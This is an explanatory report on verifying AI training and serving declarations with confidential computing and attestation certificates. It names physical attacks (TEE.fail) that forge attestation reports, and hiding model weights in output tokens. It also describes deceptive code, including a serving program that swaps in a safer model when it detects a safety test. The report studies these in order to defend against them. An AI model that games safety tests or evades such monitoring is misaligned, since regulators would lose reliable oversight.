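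The regulator does not need to be online during the run, so it usually cannot supply a fresh random number. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a challenge based on the time instead. For individual answers from a model, they prefer random numbers that the verifier publishes with an expiry date, because a prover could otherwise run a prompt many times and certify only the best answer.

PAL\*M can certify most stages of a model's life cycle: dataset preparation, dataset statistics, training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), benchmark tests, single answers and whole chat sessions.

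### One hash for a dataset in any order

Large datasets are hard to verify by hashing because they often stay on an ordinary disk, which the host controls, and the training program reads their records in random order. If the program hashed the whole file at the start, the host could replace records afterwards. If it instead hashed the records in sequence as it read them, each order would give a different result, so nobody could compute the reference value in advance.

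PAL\*M's solution is a *multiset hash*, which gives one value for a collection regardless of order. For a dataset of *n* records *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ that the program reads once each, the value is

MSH = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*) mod *q*.

Here *h* turns each record and its position into a large number, and *q* is a prime (2,048 bits long in the prototype). The program updates the product each time it reads a record. Since the order of multiplication doesn't change the product, reading the records in the order 2, 3, 1 gives the same value as reading them in the order 1, 2, 3.

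If the host alters record 2, one factor changes and so does the product. If it returns record 3 when the program asks for record 2, the product contains *h*(*d*₃ ‖ 2), which was not used to compute the reference value. To substitute other records without changing the product, the host would need to solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve for such large primes.

The method works only if the program reads the whole dataset. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a Merkle tree, a structure of nested hashes that lets a program check one record at a time. If an auditor has approved the dataset under an ordinary hash, PAL\*M can read the dataset once and certify that this hash and the multiset hash belong to the same data.

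### What PAL\*M costs and what its proof assumes

The prototype uses one Intel server and one H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues compared each operation with the same work in a CVM without PAL\*M's measurements. Their figures give the extra time as a share of the total:

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.014% | 5.61% |
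| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19% | 1.40% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU benchmark | 2.46% | 11.24% |
| Preparing a dataset | 0.44% | 37.64% |

The differences arise because the multiset hash takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the program does with it, while the program's own computation time varies. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B takes 311 milliseconds of computation per record, and preparing the data takes about 4 milliseconds.

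The paper's summary puts the overhead of common operations below 11%, but two measurements are slightly higher. The table lists one at 11.24%, and a 50-prompt chat session with Llama-3.1-8B reached 11.39%. These percentages also make the overhead look smaller because they are shares of the total time with PAL\*M. Compared with the chat session without PAL\*M, the increase is 12.8%. Producing a certificate for a single prompt nearly tripled the job's duration, from 15 seconds to 43.

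Most of that extra time went into hashing the weights. Hashing took only one second longer for the chat session than for the single prompt, so it would add little to the running time of a server that kept the same model in protected memory for a month. Even the 397 GB of weights in Qwen 3.5 would take about 12 minutes to hash at the same speed.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches all possible runs of a protocol for attacks. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the software that manages virtual machines. They proved that if a verifier accepts a certificate, the CVM named in it was installed, and the output came from the stated operation on the stated inputs.

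The proof assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable and that the TDX module, the quoting enclave and PAL\*M's own program are trustworthy. It also treats the CPU and GPU as one trusted unit and does not model a host that reassigns the GPU. It represents the operation only as an abstract function, so it does not cover bugs in the training software. It also excludes physical attacks, although the prover in a workload declaration owns the machine.

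Software bugs matter because a program can hash the right weights and then run something else. In a follow-up paper, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a library such as PyTorch could replace the weights after the measurement without changing the quote. Their system, EVOLVE, routes the program's memory writes, except those to its temporary stack, through a monitor in the CVM's firmware. If the monitor detects a forbidden write, it marks the result as invalid in the signed report. This catches changes that a launch measurement misses, but it is far from protecting a large model. The prototype runs models of at most 29 MB on the CPU and cannot detect writes on a GPU.

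### Attestable Audits: linking a model to its test results

A certificate can also tie a model to a safety test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer who will not share its weights and an auditor who will not share its test questions. It has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, a TEE quantizes it and signs a statement that links the hash of the smaller model to that of the original.
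2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The TEE runs the tests, releases one overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, test code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash does not match the log. Each user receives an answer with a signed statement that ties it to the prompt, the model and the score.

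The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reduced to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three tests: general knowledge (MMLU), summarization and toxic output.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
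| Same model without enclave, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 16-bit model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in their introduction compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running a language model on a CPU, which newer hardware avoids. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a performance loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured confidential inference on B200 GPUs.

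The gap in MMLU scores is a more lasting concern. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the quantized model as a valid approximation for the original, but the two models' scores can differ by several points. A regulator could rely more on the audit if it required the operator to serve exactly the weights that the auditor tested, which it could check by comparing two hashes.

### A certificate for one fine-tuning run

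Suppose the operator's permit also allows small fine-tuning jobs. In March it declares that it took model A, which the regulator has approved, and fine-tuned it on a set of customer-support conversations, going through the data twice. The result is model B. A certificate in PAL\*M's format would contain these fields:

| Field | False declaration that it would expose |
|---|---|
| Signature and Intel's certificate chain | The operator made up the certificate on a laptop |
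| Measurements of the CVM | An altered program trained on other data and reported the approved hashes |
| GPU token | The GPU was not in confidential mode, or its firmware was not approved |
| Operation and type of optimization | The operator declared quantization but fine-tuned the model |
| Challenge | The operator submitted January's certificate again for the March run |
| Hash of the starting model | The run started from a more capable, unapproved model |
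| Hash of the tokenizer, which splits text into units | The operator changed how the model reads its training text |
| Hash of the training settings | The run went through the data 20 times |
| Hash of the dataset | The operator added records on making nerve agents |
| Hash of the resulting model | The operator submitted a different, safer model for testing |

Each row works only if the regulator has something to compare the field with. It already has the hash of model A. The training settings are a short file, so the operator can hand them over for the regulator to hash. The dataset is harder to check because its hash proves only that the run used a particular collection of records. The regulator cannot tell what the records contain unless an auditor has inspected them. A separate certificate with statistics about the dataset could help, although the statistics might not reveal a small number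 of dangerous records.

The report has no field for GPU-hours, which a workload declaration should include, but the regulator can estimate them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. If model A has 8 billion parameters and the dataset has 50 million tokens, two passes over the dataset need about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one GPU would finish in about three and a half hours. Small jobs often run much less efficiently, so this is only a rough check. But if the operator declared 5,000 GPU-hours for the run, the regulator would have good reason to ask whether the chips were also used for other work.

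The declared purpose has no field either. No hash can show whether the operator made model B for customer support or for something else.

### Linking two certificates

In April, the operator declares that it is serving model B. PAL\*M can certify a chat session with the hashes of the prompt, the conversation so far, the answer, the tokenizer and the model. Suppose the model's hash in this second certificate begins with 3f9a. The regulator looks through the operator's earlier certificates and finds the same hash listed as the result of the March run.

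The regulator can now conclude that the answer came from model B, and that model B came from model A and the declared dataset. If the operator had secretly trained another model and served that one, the April certificate would contain a hash that matched no declared run, and the regulator could notice this without seeing any weights.

Any change to the weights breaks the link. If the operator quantizes model B to make it cheaper to serve, the new file has a different hash, and the regulator needs a third certificate for the quantization. Model A, where the chain starts, needs its own training certificate or, as here, approval from someone the regulator trusts. Duddu and colleagues allow for such outside approvals, such as an organization vouching for a dataset. An audit score could join the chain in the same way, through the hash of the model that the auditor tested.

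### From one GPU to thousands

PAL\*M's GPT-2 training run took just under seven hours on one H100. Even at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that comes to about 10¹⁹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

Confidential mode is less of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that it slowed training on a server with eight B200 GPUs by 10 to 13%, entirely because of encrypted communication between the GPUs. This is a much larger slowdown than for inference, and for the operator's cluster it would be like losing 1,000 to 1,300 of its 10,000 GPUs. They did not measure traffic between servers or attestation time, so the slowdown for a full cluster could be larger.

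Older GPUs without a confidential mode would need another method. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model in a CPU's TEE, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and repeats a random sample of them in the TEE. Sampling can work well against large-scale cheating. If the TEE repeats 1% of the steps, a prover who falsifies 300 of them has about a 95% chance of being caught. But if the CPU is 100 times slower than the GPU, repeating that 1% takes as long as the whole run.

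The hardest part is producing one certificate for many servers, because each of the 1,250 CVMs in the operator's cluster reads only a share of the dataset. With the multiset hash, the regulator can multiply the 1,250 partial values to get the value for the full dataset.

The weights are more difficult because the servers constantly exchange their calculated changes to the model during training, so each server's result depends on messages from the others. A single unattested server could send changes based on undeclared data, and the other 1,249 would include them in the model. Every server would therefore have to check that the messages it receives come from attested machines in the same run. CENSUS's method of tying an encrypted connection to a quote might work here, with a coordinator that checks each server once at the start. But neither PAL\*M nor Attestable Audits has tried this, and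 Chantasantitam and colleagues leave certificates for distributed training, including the problem of corrupted servers, to future work.

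## Whether the signed report can be trusted when the prover owns the machine

The certificate for the March fine-tuning run has ten fields, one of which is a signature that gives the regulator reason to believe the other nine. Condition B requires that signature to come from a genuine chip in the state the report describes. In late 2025, academic researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three physical attacks on server TEEs. All three require access to the inside of the server. A prover with its own data center always has that access, though an outside hacker seldom does.

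### What the attacks achieved

According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM are specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory called DDR4. *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), describes an attack that breaks the protections of machines with DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The paper demonstrates the attack on fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 processors, and Intel lists its fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected too.

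The attack equipment cost under $1,000, and much of it was second-hand. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000. According to Schneier on Security, the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, but a prover already has this because it administers its own servers.

In the most serious result, the researchers extracted a key from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign TDX reports containing anything they liked, on a computer with no TEE protection. On AMD's processors they extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM, which breaks confidentiality but does not amount to forging AMD's attestation reports.

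Chuang and colleagues also tried the attack against services whose users rely on TEEs because they do not trust the operator. One was BuilderNet, an Ethereum blockchain service that handles millions of dollars a month. A malicious BuilderNet operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring for a cloud customer but less so for a regulator, because a well-made forgery passes every check in the attestation exchange. The operator could fine-tune model A on records about nerve agents and sign a certificate with the hash of the customer-support dataset. The random number or time-based challenge would be correct, the certificate chain would lead to Intel, and every measurement would match its reference value. The formal proof by Chantasantitam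 and colleagues does not cover this case.

One stolen key would not cover the operator's whole cluster if the regulator kept a list of the cluster's CPUs. Each key belongs to a single server, so 1,250 reports under one key would stand out. The operator would need a key from every server it wanted to misuse. But 125 servers would give it 1,000 GPUs, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days at the rate assumed earlier. It could presumably use the same equipment to steal all 125 keys.

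### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running their workloads without any TEE protection. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged CPU report. The attack worked without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU because the GPU's report identifies the chip but not the CVM that uses it.

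One remedy is to have the CPU's signature cover the GPU's report as well as its own. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU report and details of the server into the REPORTDATA field before the CPU produces its quote. Swapping in another GPU's report would then invalidate the CPU's signature. The verifier must still trust that the program in the CVM collected the report from a GPU that is actually attached.

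A hardware connection would remove that dependence. The industry standard TDISP lets a PCIe device authenticate itself and prove its configuration, and stops another device from taking its place. AMD lists support for it from the EPYC 9005 generation onward, and Intel has a counterpart called TDX Connect. This should close the gap between CPU and GPU for a cloud customer. But the regulator still learns about the connection from a report that the CPU signs, so an operator with the CPU's key could fake the connection as well.

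An operator with that key may not need to borrow a GPU report. It could leave all eight GPUs of a server in confidential mode, where they would return a genuine report for every challenge. Those reports do not cover the program, so the operator would have to falsify only the CPU's report.

### Responses from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same answer about another attack that requires access to the motherboard. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA also acknowledged the TEE.fail findings. NVIDIA's threat model already excluded sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU.

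Schneier on Security objects that secure enclaves are supposed to guard against physical access. The companies have a point, because they did state in their technical documents that they rely on the data center for physical security. But Chuang and colleagues observe that many people deploy TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, and a workload declaration would use them for the same reason. The regulator would be using the product for something its makers say it was never designed to do.

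Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption of current CPUs through microcode, low-level code that manufacturers can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a real fix requires changes to the CPU's encryption hardware. Software countermeasures exist, but The Hacker News expects them to be expensive.

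A technical paper by Intel (2026) describes an optional mode, available on some newer chips, that stores a short check value with each small block of memory and detects any change to the block. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the memory less reliable. This mode could help against tampering, but it does not make the encryption any better at hiding what is in memory, so on its own it does not protect against TEE.fail.

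AMD's 2026 server processors, the EPYC 9006 series or "Venice", are more promising. AMD's feature table lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" as new in this generation, but doesn't name the attacks. StorageReview also reports a feature called Device Provenance that lets a chip prove its manufacturing history. AMD considered physical attacks out of scope in 2025, but has evidently decided to address them. But until outsiders have attacked a Venice server and published the result, a regulator has little basis for treating its reports as forgery-proof.

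AMD does sometimes repair flaws outside its threat model. In December 2025 it released updates for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which also required physical access. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace. Firmware updates can also fix flaws that need no physical access, such as the one in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which a malicious administrator could exploit on some Zen 5 chips. Google and Intel jointly reviewed TDX 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities, including one that could leak the TDX module's confidential memory. A regulator can deal with such bugs by refusing reports from versions older than the fix, but this doesn't work when the fix requires a new processor.

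### Who else could help a dishonest prover

So far the operator has acted alone. The regulator also depends on at least three other parties, any of which could make cheating easier.

The chip designer has the most power. NVIDIA runs the services that check GPU reports, publish reference values and provide certificate status. A dishonest designer could certify a key that belongs to no chip, publish a reference value for firmware that gives false reports, or keep a stolen key off the revocation list. The manufacturer could add a hidden circuit to the chip or copy secrets during production. If the prover rents its chips, the cloud operator could let the prover's staff into the server room.

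A domestic regulator in the United States could reasonably trust NVIDIA and Intel not to conspire with a customer against it, so it would mainly have to worry about the operator. Most of this assurance would be lost under a treaty between the United States and China. If an American company makes the declaration, Chinese inspectors have to trust reports from American chips and reference values from companies that American law can compel. If a Chinese company makes the declaration using Chinese chips, the United States has the same problem in reverse. Even a Chinese data center using NVIDIA GPUs would be difficult to verify, because the United States may trust the chip designer but cannot stop people there from opening a server.

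Baker and colleagues consider how to verify a chip from an untrusted designer. Inspectors would have to check that the chip matches its published design and that the design contains no backdoor. Reference values would have to come from a source other than the designer, and Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could produce them together by simulating a compliant startup. Inspectors would also need to check the chip's stated speed, because if a GPU could do twice as many operations as its data sheet lists, an operator could declare all of its GPU-hours and still hide half the work. Measuring the firmware may not be conclusive either, because malicious firmware that takes part in measuring itself might conceal what it is.

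They sort the obstacles to trusting an AI chip's security features into six challenges, which also apply to the CPUs in the same cluster:

| Challenge | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware roots of trust |
| Poor security practices | Hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products |
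| Performance competes with security | Better protection can slow a chip or delay its release |
| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer |
| Untrusted surroundings | The prover may control the building and the network |
| Little room for repair | Nobody can usually fix a hardware flaw after manufacture |

TEE.fail appeared after most of the evidence in this list and follows the same pattern. An old design decision favored performance, the attacker controls the surroundings, and no update can remove the flaw. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger memory protection. Intel gave up that stronger protection on servers to expand the encrypted area from 512 MB to 1 TB.

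The second challenge needs some qualification. Baker and colleagues write that NVIDIA's GPUs use the broader-purpose GSP instead of a dedicated security module. This overlooks the FSP and SEC2, but both run closed firmware in a system that Gu and colleagues call proprietary and hard to inspect, so the complaint about outside scrutiny still applies.

For the last challenge, Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-center GPUs in 2023 alone, so replacing every insecure chip now in use would cost far more. At the same price, replacing the operator's 10,000 GPUs would cost $300 million. But data centers replace their chips every few years anyway, so a treaty with a long transition period might add only the difference in cost between secure and insecure designs. TEE.fail is a flaw in the CPU, so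 on servers where the CPU and GPU are separate parts, fixing it might require new CPUs and motherboards but not new GPUs.

### Guards and seals

The quickest defense against a physical attack is to keep people away from the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are much harder to attack physically, and proposes that the organization running the hardware endorse it. An ordinary attestation report covers what code is running but not where, so Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, link the CVM's report to evidence from a second security chip on the same server. A customer can then confirm that the CVM runs in a known data center and that nobody has relayed the report from a machine elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services have begun to adopt similar location checks, or lists of approved CPUs, since TEE.fail.

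These methods require the regulator to trust whoever guards the building. In the running example that is the operator, whose endorsement of its own servers gives the regulator no assurance. Proof of location becomes useful if the prover rents its chips from a company that both sides trust, perhaps in a third country, or if the regulator has its own guards at the site.

Tamper-evident enclosures would require fewer people. Inspectors could seal each server, point cameras at the racks and later examine a random sample of the seals. If the operator had opened 125 of its 1,250 servers, checking 30 would reveal at least one broken seal about 96% of the time, assuming the operator cannot repair a seal convincingly. The timing of the sealing matters more than the sample size, because a copied key keeps working after the attacker has removed the equipment and closed the lid. A seal is therefore of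 little use on a server that the operator has already had unsupervised for a year. The regulator would have to seal new servers before delivery, or obtain new keys for existing servers.

Even so, this seems the most practical remedy for the next few years. It needs no new chips, and arms-control inspectors have long worked inside buildings whose owners do not trust them. Monitoring devices outside the chip would need similar protection, but both sides could design these devices from scratch.

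### Security hardware that both sides can inspect

In the longer term, designers could put the security functions into a small separate module with a public design. Baker and colleagues want such modules for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, thoroughly vetted before chip companies adopt them. AMD's EPYC 9006 already includes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Baker and colleagues warn that the verifier must still confirm that the module is a working part of the chip and not a decoy.

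To check that chips match their published design, inspectors would take a random sample apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the design. Chip companies already use these techniques to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it. Inspectors could work faster by using several copies of the chip and scanning a different layer in each. They could also save time by examining only the security module, which is a reason to keep the module small.

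*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) would separate the parts physically. Many modern processors consist of several smaller chips mounted on a common base, and the design moves the security functions into that base. The chips can communicate only through it, so they cannot fake their identities to one another. A trusted domestic factory could make the base, because it needs only older 65 or 90 nm technology. If the prover and verifier were rival states, each would want the factory on its own territory, or at least inspectors on the production line, and the prover would fear that the verifier had built the base to spy on its models.

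Key revocation is cheaper and already exists. Baker and colleagues point out that a designer can cancel a stolen key, so one theft need not do permanent damage. This works well when the key's owner is the victim, since a cloud customer will eventually hear about a break-in that its provider discovers. In a workload declaration, the thief is the prover, who has an incentive to hide the theft, so the regulator would first have to detect it by other means. Revocation also gives the designer power that could be used politically. A government that controlled the revocation list could cancel the keys of a rival's chips and make honest declarations impossible to verify.

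Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets a precise specification, could remove many of the bugs that reviewers now find one at a time. Baker and colleagues think it is realistic for the small layer of software that manages virtual machines, which can be tens of thousands of lines long, compared with millions for Linux. Labor has been the obstacle. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, whose proof appeared in 2009, took 20 person-years.

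Baker and colleagues note that progress in AI could reduce the effort this method requires and make it practical for more software. Code such as the TDX module would be a good candidate, and two rival governments could each check the same proof with their own software. However, a proof about code assumes that the hardware works as intended, so TEE.fail would have worked just as well against a bug-free TDX module.

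### How long the keys will last

An attacker could also compromise an attestation key without touching the chip, by computing the secret key from the public one. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs sign with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method, on the 384-bit curve P-384. Intel's TDX quotes use the same method with a 256-bit curve. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer break either, but a large enough quantum computer could. The public keys are in the certificates that go to every verifier, so anyone with such a computer could forge reports for any GPU whose certificate they had seen.

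Replacements for ECDSA exist. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and two of them are signature schemes. Rival states have a particular reason to switch before relying on any report, because a government that built a large quantum computer, or found some other way to break ECDSA, might keep that secret and forge reports while the other side went on trusting them.

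Chip companies have started to prepare. AMD lists post-quantum support for the EPYC 9006 as "LMS only". LMS is a signature scheme built from hash functions, and each key can sign only a limited number of messages. This limit makes it much better suited to signing firmware updates than to signing a new report whenever a verifier asks. Intel (2026) advertises itself as the first CPU company with post-quantum-ready cryptography in its platforms, but that claim is too broad to establish that its attestation quotes use a post-quantum signature.

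Chips already in data centers are harder to update because nobody can change the secret in a GPU's fuses. New firmware might be able to derive a second key from that secret for a newer signature scheme, but the old identity key would have to sign the new one, which is convincing only while the old scheme is secure. The regulator would need to collect the new public keys of all 10,000 GPUs before the old scheme is broken and keep its own dated list. It should also record when each signed report arrives. A certificate it received in March 2026 would remain good evidence even if someone broke the signature scheme in 2028, but one that an operator first produced in 2029 could be a forgery.

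The startup code cannot be fixed this way because no update can change it. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's firmware. If an attacker could forge that signature, the GPU would accept malicious firmware as NVIDIA's own, and that firmware could misuse the new key as easily as the old one. The only full remedy for those chips would be to replace them.

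## Whether the measured code does what the declaration says

Suppose the regulator has sealed the servers and trusts the signatures. The reports show that every machine in the cluster runs version 4.2 of the operator's serving software, which the operator says only answers requests. The regulator can't confirm this claim from the reports, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, called this the most critical shortcoming of remote attestation. To find out how the software behaves, someone has to read the code or test it.

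Testing works poorly when a program's author wants to deceive the tester. If version 4.2 started a hidden training routine on one request in a million, 10,000 random test requests would have about a 1% chance of setting it off. If the trigger were a phrase of twelve random words, no realistic number of tests would find it. The regulator therefore needs someone to read the code as well.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* separates three doubts about an automated decision. The program may not do what people wanted, it may not have run on the stated inputs, and the output may not have come from it. Trusted hardware can settle the last two but not the first, because it runs a badly or dishonestly written program exactly as written.

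### Four claims about the same run

The operator's March fine-tuning run turned model A into model B. The operator could make four claims about the run, each harder to support than the one before:

| Claim | What the regulator needs besides a genuine report |
|---|---|
| This exact file ran | The file's hash |
| This file is a training program | Someone who has read or analyzed the code |
| This training run stayed within a limit | A limit that a program can measure, and a program that measures it correctly |
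| This training run is safe | Evidence that staying within the limit prevents the harm |

The March certificate lists the operation as fine-tuning. An auditor approved the program under that name, so relying on the label to show that the file is a training program means relying on that auditor.

Attestation works well for limits that the measured program enforces itself. For example, if the operator's permit caps a fine-tuning run at 10¹⁹ operations, an approved program could count operations and stop at the cap. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* takes a similar approach to differential privacy, a rule that bounds how much any one person's record can influence a model. The training program has to cap each record's contribution and add random noise. The TEE generates the noise and checks the caps by sampling, so an auditor who has approved the program can conclude that the run followed the rule.

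Following a rule shows that a run is safe only if the rule addresses the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must still show this even if a verifier can establish that a run used fewer than a given number of operations, or that a model scored below a given level on a risk test. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk, and in 2024 they described the science of model evaluation as still in its early stages. The March run used about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, far below the draft treaty's limit, but a run of that size could still teach a model about nerve agents.

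### Labeling the workload and checking the labels

Baker and colleagues outline a protocol for establishing what a workload is. It assumes that secure boot can guarantee the presence of particular system software on every chip in the cluster. This software runs beneath the prover's program and can see the memory and the GPU programs. The first three steps are:

1. The prover labels the workload. When it loads a job, it states whether the job is training or inference, and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The prover doesn't need to declare the code separately, because the system software sees the code that the prover loads.
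2. The system software checks the labels against the code and the data that it observes during the run.
3. The system software checks that the model, data and code have the required properties, for instance that the model has passed its safety tests.

A fourth step guards against missing certificates, which are a separate problem.

Instead of doing the checking itself, the system software could sign a log for the verifier to test later, or the verifier could run its own tests using confidential computing and receive only a few bits of output. Testing later lets the verifier keep its methods secret until the prover can no longer change the evidence.

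The operator would label its serving job "inference" and give the addresses that hold the weights. The system software could hash their contents, compare the result with the approved model, and watch for changes. It could also monitor how data move between chips. Baker and colleagues note that training involves repeated all-reduce operations, in which every chip contributes its numbers and receives the combined result. A job labeled as inference that kept combining updates to the weights would deserve a closer look.

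Inspecting only what enters and leaves the cluster could miss forbidden training, although it would be simpler. The prover could encode forbidden training data in harmless-looking inputs or generate it inside the cluster, then hide the finished weights in harmless-looking outputs. Suppose the prover secretly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and hid one bit of it in every token of text sent to supposed customers. If each of the 10,000 GPUs produced 1,000 tokens per second, the whole model would leave the cluster in under two hours.

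### Code written to mislead

Inspecting the cluster helps only if the verifier understands what it finds. Baker and colleagues describe a "training" program that just replaces the old weights with finished ones the prover has encoded in the training data. The hashes of the program, the dataset and the resulting model would all match the certificate, even though the model came from somewhere else. In another of their examples, a serving program switches to a safer model whenever a question looks like part of a safety test.

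The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behavior. This limit matters less here because the regulator may reject any program it can't understand, so the operator has to write code that is easy to check.

Baker and colleagues suggest such a form for training programs, for use when the verifier reruns parts of a training run. Each step has to follow two equations:

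*g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*W*ᵢ, *X*ᵢ)

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*, *X*ᵢ is a batch of training data, and *L* measures the model's error on that batch. The gradient *g*ᵢ is how the error changes with each weight. The update rule *u* computes the change in the weights from the gradients up to that step.

The verifier supplies the code that connects these functions and isolates each function from the rest. The update rule receives gradients but never sees the training data, so it can't copy finished weights from the data. The update rule also has to be short, perhaps under 10,000 characters of Python. The verifier can recompute the gradients with a method it knows to be correct. Most of the remaining opportunities for deception are in the code that runs the model and measures its error, so the verifier can concentrate on that code. If this version of the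 program is too slow for daily use, the prover can also submit a fast version, and the verifier checks that both give similar results.

A prover could still try to cheat while following the equations. For example, if *L* measured the distance between the current weights and those of a finished model, its gradients would lead straight to that model. Baker and colleagues propose checking whether most of the gradients in a sample are unusually similar, which might reveal this trick.

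The training data need similar scrutiny. An auditor could check whether words appear with the expected frequencies, or ask where a random sample of the records came from. The operator might answer by pointing to their positions in a public dataset. But someone working for the operator could have planted material in that dataset years earlier, and allowing only old datasets would make the model worse. The operator could also disguise biological sequences so that an auditor reading the records wouldn't recognize what the model would learn from them.

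In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed this whole task as an open problem, even for a verifier whose system software is trustworthy. Their constraints for reruns are lightly tested heuristics that a clever prover may get around. They also suggest storing programs securely so that inspectors can examine them again when methods improve. This seems worth doing because a government planning to cheat for ten years would have to evade the inspection methods of the tenth year as well as the first.

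### Earlier attempts to attest behavior

Computer scientists have tried to replace hashes with something more meaningful since at least 2004. Their first concern was personal computers, where every patch changed a machine's hash and a website or film company could use hashes to turn away people who ran Linux.

Haldar and colleagues proposed running programs on a trusted virtual machine like the one that runs Java, not a CVM. The verifier still identifies this virtual machine by its hash, but then sends it a small program to analyze or monitor the application. Their prototype monitored a simplified version of the Gnutella file-sharing network. It checked that each computer gave its own network address and offered only files that existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about 10 seconds with or without the checks.

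Their method required useful analyses to run on code that kept its high-level structure, and the researchers conceded that few such analyses existed. They also considered compiled machine code too low-level, so the method would suit the Python part of an AI program better than the compiled GPU programs underneath.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble relied on a trusted third party to examine a configuration and sign a certificate that the configuration has a certain property, such as keeping programs separate from one another. The computer can then prove the property without revealing its configuration. Sadeghi and Stüble left open how the third party would examine the configuration, and thought that deriving properties automatically was difficult, if not impossible.

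*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM, 2004) divides this work between certifiers and a program called a verification proxy. Certifiers vouch for individual pieces of software, and the proxy translates a machine's hashes into a list of properties. The proxy can run in an isolated compartment on the machine under inspection. In that case, the verifier has to recognize only the proxy's hash, but it must trust the certifiers.

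Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, removed the need for a central certifier. The prover and verifier agree on a list of acceptable configurations *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, and the prover shows that its own configuration *c* is on the list without revealing which one it is. Its security chip picks a random number *r* and signs

*C* = *g*ᶜ*h*ʳ mod *p*,

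where *g*, *h* and the large prime *p* are public. For each configuration on the list, both sides divide *C* by *g* raised to the power *c*ⱼ. If *c* = *c*ⱼ, the result is *h*ʳ, and the prover knows its secret exponent *r*. The prover then makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer knows the secret behind one of the *n* results but does not show which.

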